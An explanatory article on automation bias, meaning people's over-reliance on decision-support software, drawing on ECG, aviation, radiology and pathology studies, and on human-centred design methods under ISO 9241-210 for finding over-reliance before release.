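# Human-centred design methods for reducing automation bias in decision-support systems

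## What automation bias and human-centred design are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In human-centred design, developers first study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then test designs with users until the designs meet their requirements. Developers of decision-support systems can use this process to look for over-reliance before release.

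Primary care in Sweden offers an ordinary example of the problem. Most modern electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, also suggest a diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 988 ECGs from health centres in the Kronoberg region in which the software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for both, which lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding. Specialist readers found that the software had been wrong in 89 recordings (9%). Patient records included the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of these, and in 36 of the 77 the doctor had accepted the computer's diagnosis. Twelve patients began anticoagulant treatment they did not need, though their records show no major bleeding.

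Hospitals have the same problem. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) identified 382 patients whose ECGs had been wrongly read by software as atrial fibrillation. For 92 of them (24%), the doctor who ordered the test had not corrected the reading. *Rhythmic chaos* (Wang, Seow and colleagues, 2017) notes that cardiologists often receive referrals for such misdiagnoses.

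Automation bias may not explain all 36 Swedish acceptances, because some of the false readings were hard to spot and a general practitioner might have made the same mistake without the computer. A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues describe, separates the effect of the computer's advice from the difficulty of the ECGs. Hospital residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. Where the computer was right, its advice raised the share of correct readings from 53% to 68%, which is why hospitals keep the software. Where it was wrong, the share fell from 57% to 48%, a drop attributable to the advice itself.

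### The terms

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation for a decision the person still makes. Examples include the ECG program, a cockpit aid that alerts a pilot to an engine failure, and a face-recognition search that gives a detective a name.

Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow a system's advice when it is wrong, as the Swedish doctors did, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The Swedish study could not detect omission errors because it included only recordings in which the software had reported one of the two conditions.

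Flight-simulator experiments were designed to detect both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one with 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told the aided group that the aid was very good but could fail. Participants who followed a false prompt that the instruments contradicted therefore had the information to recognise the error. *Automation*, a report on a similar comparison, found that omission errors arose from the presence of the aid rather than from general carelessness. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail, much as in the ECG trial.

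A related idea is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate calls for. Complacency concerns attention over time, while automation bias concerns the use of advice in a decision, but the two overlap and either can lead a person to miss an alarm. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

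Automation bias produces over-reliance, in which users accept output they should have rejected. Under-reliance is the opposite, rejecting advice that was right. People may under-rely because they overrate their own judgement or regard advice from a machine as inferior, which is known as algorithm aversion. Tsai's residents also under-relied on the computer, misreading 32% of the ECGs for which it gave them a correct diagnosis. A remedy that only made them suspicious of the computer could have raised that figure.

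The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish this from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, while reliance is what people do. A clinician can distrust a program but have to use it anyway, or trust it and never notice which of its answers are bad. Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Under the strict definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), over-reliance occurs only when the user first had the right answer, received wrong advice and switched. If the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same objection to counting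 how often people accept advice. All 36 Swedish doctors over-relied by the broad definition, but the number by the strict one is unknown because no one recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the computer's reading.

In discussions of AI, "bias" can also mean a systematic pattern in a model's errors, for instance because one group or one disease was rare in its training data. Automation bias is a bias in the person using the model. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, which traces biases from data collection to deployment, places automation complacency mainly at deployment, when people read the model's output. The two kinds of bias can combine, as with the Kronoberg software, which was wrong in 7% of its reports of atrial fibrillation and 34% of its reports of atrial flutter. Better software could narrow that gap, but until then a doctor who accepts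 its reports unchecked is about five times as likely to be wrong with a report of flutter as with a report of fibrillation.

Automation bias also occurs with newer software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed marked automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Fluent, confident prose may strengthen the bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly.

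### Human-centred design in ISO 9241-210

The international standard for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210 (2019), which is part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2019 text is a minor revision of the 2010 version, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2025.

ISO defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. Usability has three components: effectiveness, the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals; efficiency, the time and effort they spend relative to the results; and satisfaction, how far their experience of the system meets their needs and expectations. Users of decision support can do well on some of these components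 and less well on others. A doctor who accepted every computer diagnosis in the Kronoberg sample would have been fast, possibly content, and right 91% of the time. The same approach would score perfectly in a usability test that happened to contain only correct advice.

Six principles govern the approach:

- The design rests on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
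- Evaluation from the user's point of view drives and refines the design.
- The process is iterative, meaning that the team repeats steps until it reaches the outcome it wants.
- The design addresses the whole user experience.
- The team combines several disciplines.

The first principle also covers people who are affected by the system but never operate it, such as the patient on needless anticoagulants. This is why ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred". An earlier standard, ISO 13407, had another principle that is directly relevant to automation bias, "an appropriate allocation of function between users and technology" (ISO, 1999), which means deciding what the software does and what the person does. The 2019 list has no separate entry for it.

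The practical work consists of four activities, each of which feeds the next.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and specify the context of use | Information about users, goals, tasks, resources and environment, much of it from users themselves | A description of the context, with profiles of user groups, scenarios of present work, and personas (invented but typical users) |
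| Specify the user requirements | The description of the context | A description of user needs and a specification of requirements |
| Produce design solutions | The requirements and the context | Specifications of the interaction and the interface, rough and then detailed prototypes, a working interface |
| Evaluate the designs | The designs and the requirements | Usability-test reports, field reports, user surveys, conformance results, long-term monitoring |

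Context of use is the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources, and the physical and organisational environment. In the case of the ECG program, 49% of the Kronoberg patients with a false reading had come for a scheduled routine visit and only 3% because of palpitations. The typical reader of the ECG was thus a generalist with no particular reason to be thinking about heart rhythm when the program reported a disorder. The team uses facts like these to derive user requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must let users do and under which conditions.

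The team can also return to earlier activities. ISO reasons that no one can specify every detail of an interaction at the start, because many needs emerge only when users react to a possible solution. Suppose a prototype trial shows doctors signing off false reports of flutter. If the layout is at fault, the team changes the design. If no requirement covered wrong output, the team goes back to the second activity. If the description of the context assumed a cardiologist, the team starts again from there. After release, feedback from daily use can expose problems that take longer to appear and inform the next version.

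According to its scope, the standard is an overview for people who plan and manage projects. It does not cover methods in detail, nor does it cover health and safety. A companion standard on the processes themselves, ISO 9241-220, prescribes no specific methods either and refers readers to a separate technical report for them (ISO, 2019). A team could carry out all four activities in good faith and never show a user a wrong recommendation. To find over-reliance, the team has to add other techniques, such as hazard analysis, a structured search before release for ways the system and its users could cause harm.

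### Why early decisions matter

Over-reliance has psychological causes that developers can't control, but it also depends on features of the system, many of which are fixed early in a project. One is whether the user or the system makes a judgement first. *ECG computer interpretation errors*, teaching material for doctors from Emergency Medicine Cases, passes on the advice that a non-expert should cover up the computer's report before reading the trace, because it is otherwise "all too easy to be biased by what the computer says". This advice uses training to make up for a design decision, and doctors will sometimes forget to follow it. The developer could have had the software withhold its reading until the doctor had entered one, though this would be slower. In a study by Hillson and colleagues, cited by Lindow and colleagues, computer interpretation cut reading time by 25%.

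A second such feature is what appears on the screen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into two main groups. Some encourage users to consider the evidence themselves, and others use explanations or statements of certainty to help users understand how reliable the system is. Most of these remedies work through the interface, so someone has to design and build them.

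Another factor is verification cost, the time and effort that checking takes. In nine of the Swedish cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, and all nine ended with the right diagnosis. The sample is small, and the doctors who asked for a second opinion may already have had doubts. Still, the result suggests that a good check works when someone makes it. How often busy people make one depends partly on how easy it is.

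A check also has to be independent of the advice. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that face-recognition software in Jacksonville flagged Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, as an 85 percent match for a man selling a stolen car. Investigators then showed two people a photo line-up that included him. In a suit over a similar arrest, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that such a line-up proves little, because the software picks people who look like the culprit and the police then choose the other photographs to resemble the software's pick. The sheriff's office denies that the match decided Richardson's arrest. If the ACLU is right, the flaw is in the order of the procedure, and a more careful witness could not have corrected it.

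Once a system is in service, training and rules are the easiest things left to change. Bogun and colleagues responded to the uncorrected ECGs by calling for better education of physicians. Rules can also fail. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which police policy already treated a face match as only a lead, but the plaintiff alleges that a detective relied on nothing else. The court has let the suit proceed but has not decided whether the allegation is true. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down. The UK Ministry of Defence named training as a key factor, according to FlightGlobal (2004). It also named the system's classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the firing doctrine.

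However, *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which participants who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Working in crews gave no protection. Besides training, another remedy available after release is to change the workflow around the software without changing the software itself. Lindow and colleagues proposed that the regional anticoagulation service, which already sees every patient starting treatment, should have skilled physicians re-read the ECGs.

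The case for human-centred design is therefore that studying over-reliance early gives a team more ways to reduce it. Over-reliance depends partly on decisions that developers make early, and once a system is in use, training and warnings are most of the remaining options. It would weaken this case if training alone worked as well as redesign in fair comparisons, or if redesign stopped people from accepting wrong advice only by making them reject good advice or by slowing them so much that the system was no longer worth having.

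## Why people over-rely on automated advice

Researchers explain over-reliance in four main ways. The user may have shifted attention away from the raw evidence, may be using the computer's output as a mental shortcut, may trust the system more than it deserves, or may have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the effort. These explanations overlap, and a user can accept an error for more than one reason. Designers still have to tell them apart, because a screen that makes checking easier does little for someone who has already checked and believes the computer anyway.

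*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The automation clearly contributed to the error, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the pilots never looked at the indicators, looked but did not register what they showed, or understood them and chose to follow the checklist anyway.

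### Attention and mental shortcuts

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, argues that automation bias depends on much the same attentional processes as complacency, in which competing tasks draw people away from the raw evidence. A person may even look at the right instrument and fail to register what it shows. If this account is right, designers should limit what competes for the user's attention and show the raw evidence at the moment of decision.

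Mosier, Skitka and colleagues start from the premise that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. An automated cue gives them a ready answer, and the absence of an alarm can do the same. A pilot on autopilot who hears no alarm may not compare the altimeter with the flight plan, and so miss a slow drift in altitude. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues argued that automation bias comes from limits on how much people can process, not from a belief that computers know best. This would explain why it matters whether the user or the system judges first, because a user who has already seen the system's answer may never search for the evidence themselves.

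Human-factors researchers had mostly held that automation bias arises only when people do several things at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, selected from 890, in which participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They found the bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where checking the output was complex. Competing tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation, and removing a radiologist's distractions would not eliminate the bias. The evidence is limited, though, because only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few of the 40 reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

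*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system with alerts about unsafe prescriptions. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students also consulted less of the information that would have let them verify the alerts. Neither interruptions nor a more complex task changed the size of the bias. This is hard to explain by divided attention alone. It fits better with the idea that people use advice as a shortcut, since the students checked less even when they had no other demands on their time.

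### Excessive trust

People over-trust a system when its reputation or a run of good results leads them to believe it is more capable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. Seeing the aid make mistakes can lower this trust, but explaining why the aid might err can restore some of it, even among people who know that the aid has made twice as many errors as they have.

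Trust seems to matter more when the evidence is easy to reach. In an early study by Skitka and colleagues, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow advice that contradicted the available information, but in their 2000 study the relationship was fairly weak. They attribute the difference to participants in the early study having all the relevant data close at hand. When information takes work to find, whether people find it depends on their vigilance and effort, and their beliefs about computers matter less. If this is right, putting the evidence on the same screen as the advice will prevent some errors, and most of those that remain will come from trust in the computer.

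People also follow systems they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think the tools especially reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it comes from institutional incentives. A design team that measured only how often users accept advice could not distinguish the two, and might try to correct excessive trust that its users don't have.

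### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues classify cases of automation bias by what the user did with evidence against the system's advice. In weak automation bias, the user follows the system without consulting readily accessible evidence. This is close to complacency, and in high-stakes work they regard it as a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, the user has attended to the contrary evidence, and may have formed an independent judgement from it, but still defers to the system. "Strong" refers to the deference, not to how often the error occurs or how much harm it does.

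Both types require evidence that a person in that role could recognise as contradictory with reasonable effort. Evidence that the design or the workload puts out of reach does not count. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this condition to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. According to reports they cite, analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds. Others have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the deaths resulted from wrongful use or misuse of the system. When users could not have checked the advice, a design team therefore needs to look for the fault outside the users' psychology.

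Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust depends on how well a system actually performs, regardless of the user's confidence. They are answering the objection that strong bias may not exist at all, since people who abandon their own judgement may simply have little confidence in it, and deferring to a system with a good record is then rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular but legitimate earnings is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such earnings, but defers to it because it has usually been right.

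The example is more persuasive than the general answer. Anyone who sensibly defers to a better judge will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a single bad outcome cannot prove over-trust. The loan officer is at fault because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case and disregarded it.

The same article describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that provides more direct evidence. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then received advice, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. A game among strangers is very different from work in a hospital,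 but these participants had already assessed the evidence, so making it easier to access would not have helped them.

### When checking is worth the effort

Users may also skip a check because checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. A simplified model of this choice assumes that a user checks a piece of advice when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the user accepts wrong advice, and C is the effort needed to check the advice. L and C must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

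Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and that each accepted error causes 100 minutes of later work. A user who believes that 10% of the advice is wrong would expect a check to save 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 minutes, well above the 2 minutes it takes. The break-even error rate is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. Below that rate, a user who follows the rule stops checking altogether. The table applies the rule to 1,000 pieces of advice, for users who know the true error rate.

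| Share of advice that is wrong | Value of one check (minutes) | Does the user check? | Errors the system makes | Errors the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 4.0 | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| 2.4% | 1.9 | No | 24 | 24 |
| 1% | 0.8 | No | 10 | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, the system makes 24 errors in 1,000 pieces of advice instead of 100, but the user accepts all 24, up from 20 before. The user has good reason to stop checking, because checking all 1,000 pieces would take 2,000 minutes and save about 1,920. A more accurate system can therefore lead users to accept more errors, at least until it improves enough to make up for the lost checks.

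The user's loss from an accepted error may also be much smaller than the total loss. If harm to the patient raises the total loss to the equivalent of 500 minutes, the break-even error rate is 0.5%. At error rates between 0.5% and 2.5%, a check is worthwhile for everyone combined but not for the person who has to make it.

Beliefs about p can also be wrong, and an average is often a poor guide. The Kronoberg ECG software, for example, has error rates of 9% overall, 7% for fibrillation and 34% for flutter. Suppose that a proper check means consulting a cardiologist, which takes 10 minutes, and keep the other numbers as before. A doctor who knows only the average values a check at 7.2 minutes and never makes one. A doctor who knows the separate rates values it at 5.6 minutes for fibrillation and 27.2 for flutter, and consults the cardiologist about every report of flutter. The two doctors differ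 only in their information, which a designer can supply.

Even an easy check is useless if it almost never catches errors. The ACLU makes essentially this complaint about photo line-ups built around a software match. Users who stop checking advice also tend not to start again, because they rarely discover that it was wrong and so have little reason to correct themselves if they underestimate its error rate.

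The main objection to this account is that people do not choose their lapses of attention. A pilot who misses an altitude drift has not weighed the possible loss against the effort of a glance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which would be surprising if users were making a deliberate calculation that a warning could alter. Strong automation bias does not fit the rule either, because the user has already made the check and then disregards the result. The inequality is best kept for decisions in which someone knows that a check is available and skips it. It can help a designer estimate when that will happen, but it should not be used to blame users or to assume that higher penalties will make them notice more.

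### Conditions that raise or lower the bias

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields with a focus on health care. They name workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence the bias, and experience, confidence and trust among the relevant user characteristics. Several of these factors affect the inequality. Under a heavy workload, each minute of checking takes time needed for other tasks. A complex task can make a check harder to carry out and less likely to reveal the error. But workload can equally affect attention, and finding more errors among busy users does not by itself show which mechanism is responsible.

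According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias also tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. An aid that tells the user to shut down an engine, without indicating its confidence in that advice, has both features.

Evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and another in which they relied on it less. The effect may depend on how long the advice takes to read, since a hurried user might ignore a long explanation but accept a single number.

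Experience does not always prevent over-reliance. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety trade article, summarises Goddard and colleagues' conflicting findings. People with more experience and more confidence in their own decisions rely less on technology, but growing familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Experience of the task and experience of the tool may therefore have opposite effects on reliance. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

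Self-confidence is hard to separate from trust in automation. Lee and Moray (1992, cited in Rosbach et al.) found that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A novice may therefore defer to a mediocre system that an expert would ignore, even if both trust it equally.

### Experience and time pressure in three medical experiments

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system, which they presented as real. Twelve of its suggestions were wrong. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast finding is and what should happen next. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among the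 moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

The three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but was still wrong more often than right. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it does not show how accurate each group would have been alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes the experiment among its nine main studies and treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

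The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model. Its 28 participants, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with the model's predictions on screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched from their own earlier answer to the AI's side of that line. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

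Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include every case in which no harmful change was possible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate among cases where the bias could have occurred must therefore be higher. The AI still helped overall, and without a time limit the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

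Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 cases as strong automation bias, in which experts gave up their own correct judgements. That reading is doubtful because the experts had made those judgements two weeks or more before they saw the AI's advice, and may not have remembered them. Some would probably have given a different estimate the second time anyway, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. The experts made 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones, which suggests that they gained nothing by switching, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

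Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each, but the errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Across all estimates, participants also gave the AI's number more weight when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues present the comparison of error sizes, which rests on 19 cases per condition, as descriptive only. If the difference holds up elsewhere, a team that only counts accepted errors could wrongly conclude that hurrying its users does no harm.

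Participants with more years of practice relied on the AI somewhat less. Those who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, though this result was borderline. But participants who were confident while using the AI relied on it more, and average confidence rose when the AI was present. A user who reports feeling sure of an answer may therefore feel that way because of the advice.

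*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident assessed 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one in which the estimate agreed with expert opinion and one in which it did not, and the researchers randomly assigned each resident to one set of versions.

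The wrong estimates reduced the early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next from 77.3% to 45.3%. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, which would mean missed or delayed cancer diagnoses. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. They also recognised the bad advice more readily, giving the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. Some of the difference between the groups reflects skill rather than reliance, since even with correct AI estimates the early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group.

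Surprisingly, fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong advice almost completely, while very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment did not. The form of the evidence may explain part of this. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used written descriptions generated by a language model, so the residents never had to find a lesion in an image. Written findings can be compared with a risk estimate in seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion about a mammogram has to search the image again. If the effort of checking accounts for the difference, experience protects people best where checking is easy. No one has tested this directly, and the two experiments also differed in their cases and scoring.

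### Matching changes to causes

Design teams can rarely be certain what is causing people to over-rely on automated advice, and a change that helps with one cause may have no effect on another. The table lists the main options.

| Cause of over-reliance | What a designer can change | Where the change may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is on other work | The tasks and alerts that compete at the moment of decision; whether the raw evidence is in view | The bias also occurs when people do a single task |
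| Advice replaces the search for evidence | The order in which evidence and advice appear; whether the system gives information or recommends an action | Users lose some of the time that the advice saved |
| The user trusts the system too much | What the user knows about its error rate for this kind of case | Some users see contrary evidence and still defer |
| Checking costs more than it seems worth | The steps and time needed to reach evidence independent of the advice | A more reliable system can make even a quick check seem pointless |
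| Someone else bears the loss | Who answers for the decision, and whether users learn the outcome | Fear of blame can also push people towards the system's answer |
| The user has too little time | The number of cases per user; which cases must have a check | The team may have no control over staffing or deadlines |
| The user lacks experience of the task | When beginners see the advice, and which cases they handle alone | Very experienced users also accept wrong advice |

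## Finding risky behaviours before the system is built

A design team that knows why people over-rely on advice still has to find out which causes are likely among its own users. It can learn much of this before anyone writes the software, by studying how people do the work now, showing them rough versions of the planned system, and searching methodically for ways the people and the system together could cause harm.

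Few teams involve users this early. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 papers from the past decade on operators' trust, their situation awareness or the system's explanations. Only three involved users in both design and assessment, while eight more involved them only in assessing an existing design.

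The table lists the main methods in the order a team would normally use them, though teams often return to an earlier method because of later findings.

| Method | What the team needs | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and interviews | Access to people doing the real work | An account of how they reach decisions, including shortcuts and pressures |
| Task analysis | That account, and an outline of the planned system | The steps of the task, with who does each one and on what information |
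| Cognitive task analysis | Experienced users and difficult cases they remember | The cues that experts use and beginners miss |
| Early mock-ups | The planned steps, the cues, and some realistic wrong answers | A first look at how people respond to wrong advice |
| Hazard analysis | All of the above, and known ways the software can fail | A list of unsafe actions, with causes and possible safeguards |

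Many of the examples below come from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project on AI in aviation. One of its prototypes helps a lone pilot recover from the shock of a sudden event, such as a lightning strike, by highlighting the instruments that need attention. Another suggests alternative airports when a crew cannot land as planned. A third, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), proposes the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante Airport in Spain. Air traffic controllers have tried ISA in a realistic simulator, but it has not gone into operation.

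### Observation and interviews

In contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they work. The researcher notes what people look at and in what order, what interrupts them, and what they do when two pieces of evidence disagree. Interviews then cover what an observer cannot see, such as why someone ignored a warning.

If people already use a decision-support tool, the researcher should try to find out what they think before they see its output. The Kronoberg patient records did not show what doctors thought before they read the computer's diagnosis. An observer could have asked each doctor beforehand, but the question would have made the doctor look at the trace first. Watching where doctors look would disturb their habits less.

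In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) used contextual inquiry and interviews to study life scientists and the developers of AI software. Some barriers to using the software well arose outside its design, during planning, during the scientists' first use of the software, and in finding time to learn and explore it. Simkute recommends training, support while the software is being introduced, and continuing contact between users and developers.

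The study was mainly about why experts do not adopt AI, so it is better evidence about under-reliance than about over-reliance. But the same barriers could plausibly cause both, because a scientist who has never had time to learn where a program fails would find it hard to reject its mistakes. A team that reviewed only the screens would have missed this lack of time.

Observation has limits. People may work more carefully when someone is watching, and a week of visits may include none of the rare cases in which over-reliance does the most damage. The new tool will also change the work that the researcher described.

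### Signs to record

Before a new system is built, an observer can look for workplace features that make later over-reliance more likely. One is having to look at another screen for evidence. In HAIKU's emergency simulations, a separate display to the captain's left summarised the assistant's assessment of the situation. Kirwan (2025) reports in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that the pilots did not use the supporting displays there because they were dealing with an emergency, so an explanation on that screen would not have stopped them from following bad advice.

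Observers should also record which checks people skip when they are busy, so they need to visit on busy days as well as quiet ones. The controllers who tried ISA said they would probably use it when their workload was high. It would help them most then, but they would also have the least time to check it.

The observer can also ask how managers measure performance, and what happens to someone who takes longer than colleagues to make a decision. ISA's developers hoped it would increase the number of arrivals and departures controllers could safely handle. If an airport judged its controllers by that number, a controller who stopped to question a proposal would look less productive, even when the proposal was wrong.

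Remarks such as "the system cleared it" suggest people have begun to treat the tool as responsible for the decision. Interviewers can ask who would have to answer for an error. Kirwan describes a double bind for pilots and controllers, who may have to justify following faulty advice after one accident and ignoring advice after another. Users who think ignoring advice is riskier for them may accept advice they doubt, much like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools to protect themselves.

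Automation bias remains a risk even when people work slowly. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers the review of nuclear safety submissions, where reviewers have months and several people examine the same material. Stein argues that reviewers may become used to a long run of reliable output, and that each may assume someone else has checked it. They may also take the absence of a warning as evidence of safety when the software could not detect the problem. Stein draws on research from medicine, aviation and defence rather than a study of nuclear reviewers, so these are possibilities for an observer to investigate.

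### Task analysis

In task analysis, the team writes down each step of the work, who performs it, what information it requires and what follows from it. HAIKU used operations sequence diagrams, which show on a timeline what the person and the software each calculate and do. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) drew them for ISA in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

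Suppose one aircraft is about to land, another is waiting to take off, and a third is due to land after the take-off. If the third aircraft is approaching too fast, ISA proposes that it land before the take-off. Its new number in the order blinks on the controller's display, with a short explanation. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes the controller's options. Controllers accept the proposal by clearing the aircraft in the new order, or reject it by selecting the departing aircraft and clearing it for take-off by radio, after which the software restores the old order. If they do nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

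The display looks the same whether the controller has agreed to a change in the aircraft order or has not noticed it, a weakness that is obvious when the design is laid out step by step. The trials offer some support for this concern, as Kirwan and colleagues report that some participants missed the arrows that marked a new order. The controller must still clear each aircraft to take off or land and could catch a mistake then, but may by that point be reading the order straight from the display.

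Task analysis lists the judgements people make but gives little detail about how they make them. A diagram can contain the step "controller checks the gap between aircraft" without showing what an experienced controller looks at to decide whether the gap is large enough.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis fills in that detail. In one common form, the critical decision method, an expert recalls a difficult case and the interviewer reconstructs it as a timeline. For each decision, the interviewer then asks what the expert noticed, which other explanations seemed possible, what would have changed the decision, and what a beginner would have overlooked.

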